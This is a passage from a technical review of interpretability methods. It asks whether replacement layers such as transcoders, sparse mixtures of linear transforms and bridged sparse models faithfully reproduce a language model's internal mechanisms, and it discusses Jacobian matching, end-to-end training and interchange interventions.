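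The modular addition networks had no sparsity penalty on their activations, but their architecture still favored some mechanisms over others. Training tended to settle on whichever operation the network could perform most easily, either multiplication through attention or absolute values through ReLU. A transcoder also has a fixed architecture, which may suit other mechanisms better than the one it is meant to copy.

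Training on narrow data doesn't penalize the shortcut. The Boolean transcoder was trained only on the 16 inputs that its lookup table covers, and random examples almost never revealed the error around $p$. Ameisen and colleagues hope that training on varied text reduces the problem, but varied text can still repeat some passages many times. A standard licence that appears in thousands of software projects is a repeated data point much like $p$, and a transcoder with millions of features can easily devote a few to it.

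## The view that matching each layer's output is enough with the right architecture

Both transcoder shortcuts in the previous section arose in replacements trained to match the original at every layer, so this kind of training can't rule out a different mechanism. The case for relying on it anyway is that it fairly tightly limits how the mechanism can differ. Experiments on the original model can catch some of the remaining differences, and a better design for the replacement layers might prevent much of the rest.

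### How much layer-by-layer matching rules out

A replacement trained only on the original's final predictions could compute them in any order and with any intermediate results. Ameisen and colleagues instead add up the squared error at every layer,

$$L_\text{MSE}=\sum_{\ell}\lVert \hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2,$$

so their replacement has to reproduce each intermediate result of the original's MLP layers. During training, every layer also receives the original's own residual stream as input. A later layer therefore can't learn to repair the mistakes of an earlier one, and the layers can't pass information along in a form that the original doesn't use.

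There is only one nonlinear step between one matched layer output and the next. A transcoder has the same form as an MLP layer, so it cannot implement a different multi-step algorithm and can differ only in how it divides up that single step. This argument is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, because their features can bypass several nonlinear steps at once. Lange and colleagues attribute depth collapse to this bypassing.

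The language model with known output vectors in *Sparse Transformer* offers some support for this view. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, with only eight active at a time. A transcoder recovered the output vectors better than a sparse autoencoder did, and had a lower normalised error (0.01 against 0.038). It did so even though the autoencoder had the easier task of copying its own input, and every output was exactly the kind of sum that an autoencoder is designed to represent. The transcoder still did better with four active features instead of eight, when it no longer had the same form as the layer. Learning to compute the layer's output from its input evidently helps to find the real units.

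Matching a layer's output doesn't determine the transcoder's feature directions, though. The transcoder with eight active features could have represented the layer exactly, and its error was only 1%, yet its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones. In an ordinary model, the loss constrains the features even less. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting weights within each pair. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 in one had a close match in the other.

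### Safeguards in circuit tracing

Circuit tracing, the method of Ameisen and colleagues, doesn't rely only on matching each layer's output. Their full replacement for the 18-layer model matches the original's next token only about half the time. The test is fairly hard, because it includes only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. It is also harder than training, because each layer receives the imperfect outputs of the replaced layers below it, and errors build up.

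To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which say how much each token position reads from each of the others. They also record the factors by which the model rescales its residual stream. The local model uses transcoder features in place of the MLP neurons but keeps these recorded values fixed. Finally, at every layer and token position, it adds an error term

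$$\varepsilon^{\ell}=y^{\ell}-\hat y^{\ell}$$

as a constant, so that each layer's output is exactly right.

Freezing the attention patterns and scaling factors makes the connections between features linear. The input to a feature $t$, before its activation function, is

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $s$ runs over earlier features, the tokens of the prompt and the error terms. The value $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is a fixed connection strength for this prompt. A researcher can then read off how much each source contributed, and these contributions form the attribution graph.

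This exact match is not evidence of faithfulness, because an untrained transcoder would match just as well once the error terms corrected its mistakes. The important measure is the share of the graph made up of error terms, which have no inputs and no explanation. In one case, the model refused a scrambled-letter request for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

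Frozen attention has a similar drawback. It keeps the original model's routing of information, so the replacement can't get the routing wrong, but it doesn't explain the routing either. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that fires after "(b)" on correct answers. It didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year, because that step ran through attention.

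The more important safeguard is to test the graph's predictions on the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path that works out the final digit and others that estimate the size of the answer. When the researchers set the features for "ends in 6" to the negative of their normal values, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they did the same to the features for "ends in 9", the answer was 91, and by the same reasoning it should have been 92.

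Some of these confirmations are weak evidence because the experiments could hardly fail. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows from the fixed weights between them. If feature A excites B and B excites C, it is more informative to test whether suppressing A also reduces C in the original network. The experiments are also fairly coarse, since the researchers usually change several features at once, often by more than their normal range, and report the layer at which the effect is largest.

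Two broader tests better show how reliable the graphs are. In the first, Ameisen and colleagues individually switched off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. In the second, they made the same small change in the local replacement and in the original, and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised error of about 0.4. The differences then grew with every layer.

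In the second test, the responses of larger transcoders were slightly less accurate in direction and much less accurate in size. The researchers suspect that the size errors come from freezing the scaling factors, which in the original network would adjust to the change. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities. So the graphs are a good source of hypotheses about short chains of features, but a claim about a long chain needs its own experiment.

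### The rank limit on a transcoder

If simply making transcoders larger doesn't make them more faithful, the problem may lie in their form. On a given input, only the active features affect how a transcoder responds to a small change. Its Jacobian is

$$J_\text{TC}(x)=\sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i\,e_i^\top,$$

where $e_i$ is the encoder direction of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its decoder direction. Each term reacts to change along one input direction and moves the output along one output direction, so it has rank one. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can respond to, and a sum of $k$ rank-one terms has rank at most $k$. The rank of a transcoder's Jacobian therefore can't exceed its L0.

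An ordinary MLP layer has no such limit, because most of its neurons respond at least slightly to most inputs. In Gemma 3 4B, the residual stream has 2,560 dimensions. One open transcoder for this model averages 47 active features in a layer two thirds of the way up. So at a typical token, at least 2,500 independent directions of change in the input have no effect on the transcoder's output, while the original layer may respond to any of them.

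The limit also caps Jacobian alignment. If $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$ are the singular values of the original's Jacobian, which measure how strongly it responds along each independent direction, then the best alignment possible with $k$ active features is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}s_i^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}}.$$

In the two-input example from the first section, the original responded equally in two directions and the replacement had one active unit, so the cap was $\sqrt{1/2}$, or 0.71, and the replacement reached it. If Gemma's layer responded equally in all 2,560 directions, the cap for 47 features would be 0.14. Real layers respond much more strongly in some directions than in others, which raises the cap.

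Shabalin and Piotrowski measured an alignment of about 0.3 for a transcoder on this layer and computed the highest alignment the rank limit allows. They also tested the original's most active neurons, using as many neurons as the transcoder has active features so that both faced the same rank limit. In the late layers of three Gemma models, these neurons came fairly close to the cap and scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders. The rank limit explains why no transcoder with so few active features gets near 1, but it can't explain why the transcoders' trained features do worse than the original's own neurons.

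### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues propose a replacement layer without this limit. They argue that transcoders break a computation into a huge number of tiny pieces, giving addition as an example. Ameisen and colleagues had found "lookup table" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that each handle one combination of digits, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

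A transcoder needs such features because of how a single feature adds up its inputs. Suppose that the two numbers $a$ and $b$ contribute separately, so that the feature's value before its activation function is $p(a,b)=u(a)+v(b)-c$. Then

$$p(1,4)+p(2,3)=p(1,3)+p(2,4).$$

If a feature fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left-hand side is positive, so the feature must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no single feature can detect exactly the pairs that sum to 5. A transcoder has to recognise particular combinations first, then collect them in a later layer.

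Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that simple transformations can do arithmetic. If the ten digits are placed around a circle, 36 degrees apart, adding 6 means rotating by 216 degrees. This takes 9 from 324 degrees to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees, where 5 is. Ten rotations, one for each final digit of the first number, could replace a hundred lookup features. But a transcoder feature can't rotate anything, because it always writes in the same direction.

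A sparse mixture of linear transforms can. Its formula is

$$f(x)=\sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x-b_t)\;U_tV_t\,x.$$

The first factor is a gate, which works like the activation of a transcoder feature and is zero for most transforms on any given input. The second applies a whole matrix to the input, so what the transform writes depends on $x$. To limit the number of weights, Lindsey and colleagues build each matrix from a tall matrix $U_t$ and a wide matrix $V_t$, which keeps its rank low. They obtained their best results with a mix of ranks:

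| Rank of each transform | Number of transforms |
|---|---|
| 512 | $N$ |
| 256 | $2N$ |
| 128 | $4N$ |
| 64 | $8N$ |
| 32 | $16N$ |

Each row has the same total rank, $512N$, and so roughly the same number of weights. For an equal total number of weights, this mix did better than transforms that all had the same rank. The rank of the Jacobian can reach the sum of the ranks of the active transforms. For example, ten active transforms of rank 32 allow a rank of 320 with an L0 of only 10.

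On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest mixtures had a better combination of error and L0 than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. The largest of those transcoders had about 10 million features. The transcoders' improvement was levelling off, although Lindsey and colleagues say poor tuning could be the reason.

They compared Jacobians only on the 18-layer model. At the same L0, the mixtures agreed with the original layer substantially better than transcoders did. The transcoders' agreement fell as they grew, while the mixtures' stayed more stable. The rank limit can't have caused that fall, because at a given L0 it is the same for small and large transcoders. A more likely cause is that larger transcoders have room for more narrow features, which give the right output on the inputs they fire on but respond wrongly to small changes. The datapoint feature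 that Olah found is an extreme example.

Comparing mixtures and transcoders at the same L0 favours the mixtures, because a single active transform of rank 512 counts as one unit even though understanding what it does requires understanding a large matrix. Lindsey and colleagues found it about as easy to see when a transform is active as when a transcoder feature is. One transform fires on full stops, for example, and another on Spanish text. What a transform does to its input was harder to interpret. They had the most success when they trained sparse autoencoders before and after the layer and traced which features a transform connected on a given prompt. Some of the connections made sense, but many ran through transforms that respond to common words such as "is". They describe all these results as preliminary.

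It is also not certain that lookup features misdescribe how models add. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the original model's neurons also sum their inputs before applying a nonlinear function, so the original may need similar intermediate steps. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one MLP layer. In the transcoders Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, the features with a strong effect on the answer were copies of those neurons, and removing their contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

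### Skip transcoders and Mixture of Decoders

A simpler way around the rank limit is the skip transcoder, which adds a linear path from input to output:

$$\text{Skip}(x)=W_\text{dec}z+Sx.$$

The linear path adds the matrix $S$ to the Jacobian, which can then have full rank. But $S$ is the same for every input, so it can capture only the fixed part of the layer's response. A few rank-one features still have to capture everything that depends on context. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added such a path to a replacement made of the most active neurons, reconstruction improved but KL divergence did not.

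Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, go further with the Mixture of Decoders. This layer first computes a set of hidden neurons $z$, as many as the original layer has and with no sparsity imposed. A sparse gate then selects a few "experts", each of which turns the hidden neurons into an output with its own matrix:

$$\text{MxD}(x)=\sum_n a_n W_n z,\qquad W_n=\text{diag}(c_n)\,D.$$

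All experts share the matrix $D$, and expert $n$ rescales the outputs of $D$ by the numbers in $c_n$. If none of these numbers is zero, $W_n$ has the same rank as $D$. Sharing $D$ makes it practical to use many experts. In the version for GPT-2, 21,490 separate matrices would need about 51 billion weights, while the shared form needs about 19 million.

Oldfield and colleagues tested it on four models with up to 3 billion weights. At every level of sparsity, replacing an MLP layer with it raised the model's loss less than using a transcoder or a skip transcoder did. Its reconstruction errors were up to ten times smaller. In tests of how well single units pick out known concepts, it was competitive with transcoders.

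Low error is less informative for this design than for a transcoder, because the layer can contain much of the original without explaining it. If one expert were always on with all its scaling factors set to 1, the layer would have exactly the form of the original MLP layer and could copy it, which would be perfectly faithful but explain nothing. The trained layers did develop a shared expert that performs a common base transformation, which lets the other active experts specialise. Early tests showed that training can avoid the shared expert with a small loss in performance, but the dense hidden neurons remain.

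### What a more flexible layer can get wrong

A more expressive replacement layer can perform computations that the original can't. A ReLU layer is piecewise linear, so doubling a change in the input doubles its effect as long as no neuron switches on or off. A gated linear transform multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. With one input and a ReLU gate, $\text{ReLU}(x)\cdot x$ equals $x^2$ for positive $x$, which a ReLU layer can only approximate with many short linear pieces. If the original approximates $x^2$ this way, the replacement could show a single multiplication that never takes place in the original. This kind of difference separated the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm in the modular addition networks.

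The best reply is that most current models no longer use plain ReLU layers. In the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, each neuron is already a product of two quantities,

$$\sigma(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)\,d,$$

where $g$ and $u$ are directions that the neuron reads and $d$ is the direction it writes. Apart from the threshold $b_t$, this is the formula of a transform of rank one. Oldfield and colleagues make a related point when they show that the first half of such a gated layer is itself a mixture of rank-one linear experts. A transform of rank 512 is then equivalent to 512 gated neurons that share one gate, so a wide enough gated layer could compute anything the mixture can. For these models the transcoder has the less natural form, because its features can't multiply.

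This reply still leaves one real difference, because each of the original's neurons has its own gate, while a transform switches hundreds of operations on and off together. Training encourages this bundling whether or not the original does it, because Lindsey and colleagues scale a transform's sparsity penalty by the Frobenius norm of its matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Bundling 512 independent rank-one operations of equal size multiplies the norm by only about 23, while 512 separate transforms would have 512 times the penalty of one. Because of the same square root, extra decoders add little to the penalty in a cross-layer transcoder.

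Defenders of the mixtures can also point to the Jacobian results. If the mixtures used their extra freedom to compute something else, we would expect their responses to small input changes to match the original's less closely, but they matched more closely. This is good evidence that the new form helps, although a higher rank makes a better match easier to reach. The evidence comes from one model, covers only very small changes to ordinary inputs, and doesn't show whether the original switches the same operations together. Researchers could test that by looking for groups of neurons in the original that share a gate, or by fitting a mixture to a layer with a known mechanism, such as Olah's absolute-value layer. A better form doesn't remove the incentive to find a sparser mechanism, so some researchers would put the Jacobian into the training loss instead of only measuring it afterwards.

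## The view that training should also match derivatives and internal states

Distillation means training one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. A transcoder is in effect the student of a single MLP layer, and its usual loss compares the two only on their outputs. An obvious remedy for shortcuts is to compare them on something else as well:

$$L = L_\text{output}+\lambda L_\text{sparsity}+\mu L_\text{inside}.$$

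The last term, weighted by $\mu$, measures the mismatch between the replacement and the original network in derivatives, internal states or responses to interventions. It can raise the loss for a different mechanism enough that training no longer favours it, though it can't rule one out.

### Jacobian matching

Olah proposed the Jacobian because it describes a layer's weights without the arbitrary order and scaling of the neurons. In a ReLU layer, the Jacobian at a given input is the sum, over the active neurons, of each neuron's output weights times its input weights. The reorderings and rescalings mentioned in the first section don't change this sum. Jacobians at many inputs also show which neurons are active together.

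The penalty is the squared Frobenius distance, which adds up the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices:

$$L_\text{Jac}=\lVert J_\text{MLP}(x)-J_\text{TC}(x)\rVert_F^2.$$

In a model like Gemma 3 4B, each Jacobian has about 6.6 million entries, and computing one takes thousands of passes through the layer. A random vector gives a cheap estimate. Write $M$ for the difference between the two Jacobians, and let each entry of $v$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The average of $v_jv_k$ is then 1 if $j=k$ and 0 otherwise, so

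$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Mv\rVert^2=\sum_i\sum_{j,k}M_{ij}M_{ik}\,\mathbb{E}[v_jv_k]=\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}^2=\lVert M\rVert_F^2.$$

One vector per example is enough, because the estimate is right on average and averaging over a batch reduces the noise. If $v$ has length one instead, the estimate must be multiplied by the number of input dimensions.

The absolute-value layer shows how this works. At the repeated point $p$, the layer's Jacobian in the first three dimensions is the identity, and that of the datapoint feature is all ones. The difference is

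$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&-1\\-1&0&-1\\-1&-1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which has six entries of −1, so the squared distance is 6. With random signs, $Mv=v-(v_1+v_2+v_3)(1,1,1)$. A quarter of the time all three signs agree, every entry of $Mv$ is 2 or −2, and the estimate is 12. Otherwise two entries cancel, the remaining one is 2 or −2, and the estimate is 4. The average is $\tfrac14\cdot12+\tfrac34\cdot4=6$.

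A rough calculation shows how large the Jacobian penalty has to be. If each active unit adds $\lambda$ to the loss, the datapoint feature lowers the loss by $2\lambda$ whenever $p$ appears, while the Jacobian term raises it by $6\mu$. Memorising $p$ therefore increases the loss once $\mu$ exceeds $\lambda/3$. This threshold doesn't depend on how often $p$ appears, because both changes occur only on $p$. That is an improvement on the ordinary loss, where more repetition always increases the incentive to memorise.

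The penalty removed the datapoint feature from Olah's transcoder, but the features for the three inputs involved were still rotated slightly away from the directions the original uses.

For ReLU layers, Jacobian matching is also close to something simpler. As long as a small disturbance $\varepsilon v$ doesn't switch any unit on or off,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x+\varepsilon v)-g(x+\varepsilon v)\rVert^2=\lVert f(x)-g(x)\rVert^2+\varepsilon^2\lVert J_f-J_g\rVert_F^2.$$

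A researcher could get much the same effect as matching derivatives by training the transcoder to match the original layer's outputs on slightly perturbed inputs.

More than a year after Olah's note, nobody seems to have published a test of this penalty on a language model, though Olah mentioned that colleagues at Anthropic were looking at how the idea might relate to real models. The nearest evidence is from physics. *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?* (2026) tested several versions of Jacobian matching on small networks that stand in for numerical solvers of differential equations. Penalising the mismatch along the direction of the network's own error gave a lower error than using random directions in 16 of 20 runs with the smaller networks and in 12 of 15 with the larger ones. But it had no significant advantage over adding noise to the inputs, which it beat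 in 16 of 25 runs.

If this carries over to transcoders, random directions may be a poor choice, because a residual stream has thousands of dimensions and real activations vary little in many of them. It might be better to test the directions of the errors that earlier replaced layers pass on, since those are the disturbances that will reach a later transcoder.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* also puts a Jacobian into the loss, but to make the Jacobian sparse. This makes it easier to see which features before a layer affect which features after it. The loss doesn't penalise a replacement for having a different Jacobian from the original.

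### Gradient masking and superposition

In research on adversarial attacks, which alter an input slightly to fool a network, networks sometimes learn to manipulate their own gradients instead of becoming more robust. Olah points out that a transcoder could do something similar to this "gradient masking". A feature with large weights and a very negative bias can be barely active, and so add little to an L1 penalty (which penalizes the sum of the activations), but still contribute fully to the Jacobian. For example, $\text{ReLU}(x_1-0.99)$ has an activation of only 0.01 at $x_1=1$, but its derivative there is 1.

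A transcoder could therefore keep the datapoint feature and add three barely active features that turn its all-ones Jacobian into the identity. It needs three because the matrix $M$ above has rank three. At $p$ the Jacobian distance would be zero, while the activations would add up to about 1 instead of 3. The correction would stop working a short distance from $p$, since a feature like $\text{ReLU}(x_1-0.99)$ is zero once $x_1$ falls below 0.99.

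This trick increases a penalty that counts active units, because it uses four active units to do what the original mechanism does with three. The tanh penalty in Olah's toy model comes closer to counting active units than L1 does, and Olah reports that it helped significantly. It doesn't fully rule out the trick, because tanh is almost a straight line near zero and very small activations still add very little to the penalty.

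Olah also suggests penalising the size of each active feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which is the length of its encoder direction times the length of its decoder direction. The three faithful features would each add 1 to the penalty, and the datapoint feature alone would add $\sqrt3\cdot\sqrt3=3$, so the totals are equal. But the silent features would add at least 4 (the sum of the singular values of $M$), bringing the total penalty for cheating to at least 7. The extra term would therefore discourage gradient masking, but removing the datapoint feature would still require the Jacobian term.

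Superposition may make a perfect match undesirable. Suppose the original network spreads one feature over ten neurons, each of which also helps represent other things. When only that feature is active, Olah expects the network's Jacobian to have one large singular value for the feature and nine small ones for the other things. The small ones are side effects of sharing neurons. A transcoder would need extra active features to reproduce them, even though this interference plays no part in the computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski, who measured the Jacobians of existing transcoders, also see little to gain from a perfect match.

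The result of Jacobian matching is hard to interpret because nobody knows how much of the remaining mismatch in a real model comes from superposition and how much comes from features that exist only in the transcoder. A memorised passage that appears in one example in a million would also add almost nothing to the average mismatch, even if the transcoder's Jacobian on it were very wrong.

### Training on the final output

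Another line of work compared outputs at the end of the network instead of at the replaced layer. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) argued that an autoencoder trained to copy activations uses much of its capacity on details that don't affect the model's predictions. They inserted an autoencoder into GPT-2 small, froze the model's own weights, and trained the autoencoder to minimize the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without it, plus the usual sparsity penalty.

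This made the autoencoder much more efficient. At the same L0, inserting it raised the model's loss less than 45% as much as inserting a standard autoencoder did. But the paper warns that the model might now reach the same output by a different pathway. Because the autoencoder no longer has to reproduce the activations, it could send the later layers a signal that relies on a transformation the original network never uses, or uses for another purpose.

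They therefore also trained a version with an extra term for the states of the later layers:

$$L_\text{downstream}=\frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\lVert\hat a^{(k)}-a^{(k)}\rVert^2.$$

Here $l$ is the layer where the autoencoder sits, $L$ is the number of layers, and $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat a^{(k)}$ are the states at layer $k$ without and with the autoencoder. Braun and colleagues compared three autoencoders that raised the model's loss by similar amounts:

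| | Copy the activations | Match the output only | Match the output and later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average L0 | 69.4 | 27.5 | 36.8 |
| Features in use | 26,000 | 22,000 | 15,000 |
| Increase in loss | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.125 |
| Error in later layers | Low | Much higher | Low |
| Similar features from a new random start | Yes | No | Yes |

The middle column supports the worry, since the later layers were in quite different states even though the predictions were about as good. Training with a different random start also produced a different set of features, and these sets can't all be the ones the network uses. The last column shows that the extra term largely fixed both problems and kept most of the gain in sparsity. Training took two to three and a half times as long as for a standard autoencoder.

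Matching later states is a stronger check for an autoencoder inserted into the original network than for a replacement made of transcoders. The layers after the autoencoder are unchanged, so if they receive nearly the same inputs, they carry out nearly the same computation. If transcoders replace those layers, matching states no longer establish that each layer computes its output from its input in the same way.

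Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that a short period of end-to-end training at the end gives most of the benefit. Karvonen trained autoencoders first on reconstruction alone, then added the KL term for the last 25 million tokens, weighting it at each step by the ratio of the two losses so that both counted equally. This closed 20 to 50% of the remaining gap in loss and usually matched or beat full end-to-end training, except at the highest level of sparsity. Using the KL term alone worked less well. Karvonen's explanation is that several paths through the model are plausible, so training on the output alone lets the reconstruction of the activations drift.

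The short fine-tune suggests that much of the gap comes from a simple error, not from having learned the wrong features. Small linear corrections gave a good part of the same improvement, and combining them with the fine-tune added little. A lower KL divergence doesn't reliably mean better features, since tests of their usefulness gave mixed results. In ReLU autoencoders, single features picked out known concepts better after fine-tuning, but removing a spurious correlation from a classifier worked less well.

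*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes the opposite approach and adapts the language model to a fixed autoencoder. This also lowers the loss, but researchers then study a slightly different model, which is a drawback if they want to explain the original.

When several layers are replaced by transcoders trained on the network's output, researchers must also choose what input each transcoder receives. As a comparison for their own method, Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on output KL in three ways: passing each layer's errors on to the next, giving every layer the original network's activations, or replacing one layer at a time. The choice matters because passing errors on lets a later transcoder compensate for an earlier one's errors.

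### Bridges

Gao and colleagues wanted a weight-sparse transformer to stand in for an ordinary dense model. Matching was harder here because the two models have different widths and represent information differently, so their activations are not directly comparable. The researchers therefore trained a bridge before every attention layer and every MLP layer. Its encoder $f_i$ converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, using a linear map and a step that keeps only the largest values, and its decoder $g_i$ converts them back with a linear map. Each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's own activations.

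The sparse model trains together with the bridges, on ordinary text prediction and three further terms. One is a normalised error for translation in both directions:

$$L_\text{NMSE}=\sum_i \text{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^d),h_i^s\big)+\text{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^s),h_i^d\big),$$

where $h_i^d$ and $h_i^s$ are the states of the dense and sparse models before layer $i$. The other two come from hybrid forward passes, which start in one model and finish in the other:

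$$L_{d\to s}=\sum_i D_\text{KL}\big(y^d,\;S_{\ge i}(f_i(h_i^d))\big),\qquad L_{s\to d}=\sum_i D_\text{KL}\big(y^d,\;T_{\ge i}(g_i(h_i^s))\big).$$

$S_{\ge i}$ and $T_{\ge i}$ are the sparse and dense models from layer $i$ onwards, and $y^d$ is the dense model's normal output. If both models perform the same computation up to layer $i$, either should be able to continue it from there.

A model with four blocks has eight attention and MLP layers, so there are $2^8=256$ ways to choose each layer from one model or the other. Gao and colleagues would ideally train on all of these combinations, but they use only those that switch between models once.

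Hybrid passes would detect the shortcut that Lange and colleagues found in their Boolean network, where the cross-layer transcoder's second layer does nothing. If a hybrid pass runs the original's first layer and then the transcoder's second, nothing computes the answer. Hybrid passes would not detect Olah's datapoint feature, because it gives the correct output at $p$ and the layers after it therefore receive exactly what they would have received from the original.

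The results on dense models are preliminary. Gao and colleagues trained two bridged sparse models for the same four-layer dense model, which predicts Python code. In one, they found a channel that records whether a string opened with a single or a double quote. They gave the models a double-quoted string, shifted this channel towards its value for a single-quoted string, and used the bridge to convert the shift into a change in the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

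The other experiment used a channel that is strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which should end in a colon. The prompt ended in "return True", which should be followed by a new line. Shifting the channel towards its value for "while True" made the dense model more likely to produce a colon, but the effect was weaker.

Both experiments show that a bridge can find a direction in the dense model that carries the expected information, but not that the dense model computes or uses that information through the same circuit. They also cover only two tasks, and the researchers picked the channels by hand.

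Another result in the same paper is less direct but in some ways more persuasive, because it didn't involve a bridge. One sparse model computes how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. From this, the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. It did, and long lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability. The dense models may fail for another reason, but the sparse model's mechanism led to a correct prediction about networks it was not trained to match.

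The amount of computation required seriously limits this approach. Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and they don't expect to explain a whole frontier model this way. They suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as cases of deception.

The hybrid passes themselves have worked at a much larger scale. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* applies them to models with 7 and 32 billion weights. Each of its sparse layers runs beside an MLP layer of a base model, rather than replacing it, and learns only what further training as a reasoning model changed. Since both versions use the same residual stream, the hybrid passes need no encoders or decoders. Computing them at every layer would take a lot of compute, so each training step switches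 at one randomly chosen layer. Even so, these passes and the loss on the final output together roughly triple the compute needed for training.

With an average of only 0.1 active features per token in each layer, the 7-billion-weight replacement chose a different top token from the reasoning model 13.6% of the time. Without the sparse layers, the figure was 28.5%. Replacing only some layers always gave a lower KL divergence than replacing all, which suggests that later layers weren't compensating for errors in earlier ones. The hybrid passes contributed to this, and removing that term raised KL divergence, as the first section noted.

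The paper also tested its findings on the original reasoning model. About 5,600 features, 2.5% of the total, account for words of hesitation such as "wait". Removing them from the replacement shortened its answers by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same features in the reasoning model also shortened its answers, with a slight loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that the features have a similar role in both models. But the replacement keeps the reasoning model's attention layers and the base model's MLP layers, so it already shares most of the original's mechanism, which makes this a much easier test than replacing whole MLP layers.

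### Swapping internal states between inputs

In every hybrid pass, the states come from the same input that the model is processing. An interchange intervention instead takes a state from one input and puts it into the computation for another. Wu, Geiger and colleagues made this a training objective in *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (2021). They were concerned that ordinary distillation may push a student to copy all aspects of the teacher's internal states, even those that don't affect the output.

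One training step works as follows. Both models process a source input, such as "The water ___ solid", and store the states at matching places. They then process a base input, such as "I ate some ___", with the stored states in place of their own. The teacher might now predict "pizza" and the student "salad". The loss compares these altered predictions:

$$L_\text{swap}=\sum_{x_1,x_2}\text{CE}\big(S_{N\leftarrow x_1}(x_2),\;T_{\Pi(N)\leftarrow x_1}(x_2)\big).$$

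$S_{N\leftarrow x_1}(x_2)$ is the student's output on the base input $x_2$ when its states $N$ are set to the values they had on the source input $x_1$. The alignment $\Pi$ specifies which of the teacher's states correspond to $N$, and the cross-entropy CE measures how much the two predictions differ.

The teacher was BERT, a 12-layer language model, and the students had three or six layers. Wu and colleagues averaged their results over 15 runs. Swapping lowered perplexity from 15.69 to 13.59 for the six-layer student and from 29.51 to 24.85 for the three-layer student. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so the six-layer student's values correspond to typical probabilities of about one in 16 and one in 14 for the right word. Aligning every layer of the student lowered perplexity more than aligning only one or two.

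The purpose of the work was to improve performance, and these gains show that a student learns more from the teacher's altered predictions than from its normal ones alone. They don't show whether the student also ended up with the same mechanism. The students' initial weights came from some of the teacher's layers, which gave them a head start on matching its mechanism as well as its performance.

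How much a swap can reveal depends on how much it replaces. Wu and colleagues swapped the whole state at 30% of the token positions. This tests how a model combines information across positions, but it can't expose a shortcut inside the next MLP layer. An MLP layer processes each position separately, so after the swap it receives a state that the other text would also have given it.

Swapping smaller pieces can expose such shortcuts. In the absolute-value toy, if we start from the base input $p$ and replace only its first value with 0.3 from another example, the original layer returns $(0.3,1,1)$ in the first three dimensions, while the datapoint feature returns $(0.3,0.3,0.3)$. *CAuSE* (2025), which trains a model to explain a classifier's decisions, swaps one neuron at a time and minimises the KL divergence between the two models' outputs. It must assume that every neuron in one model corresponds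 to a known set of variables in the other. This is a strong assumption for a replacement meant to discover the right variables. A bridge could learn this correspondence, but then a swap might fail only because the bridge translates badly.

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) applies the same idea to explanation. It trains a stand-in for a black-box model on pairs of texts that differ in one concept. The stand-in has to give the right output for the original text and, after part of its internal state is swapped, for the altered text. This ties a particular internal state to a concept people understand, but only for concepts that the researchers chose beforehand and have paired texts for.

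Swaps can also serve as a test after training. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) uses them to check a reduced network against the original and bounds how often the two disagree. If no output score differs between the models by more than $\varepsilon$, they can disagree about the top answer only when its lead in the original is at most $2\varepsilon$. The share of swaps where a score differs by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most the average squared difference divided by $\varepsilon^2$. For example, with an average squared difference of 0.01 and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the models disagree on at most 4% of swaps, plus those where the original's lead is 1 or less. The bound applies only to the kinds of swap sampled.

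### Training on the test

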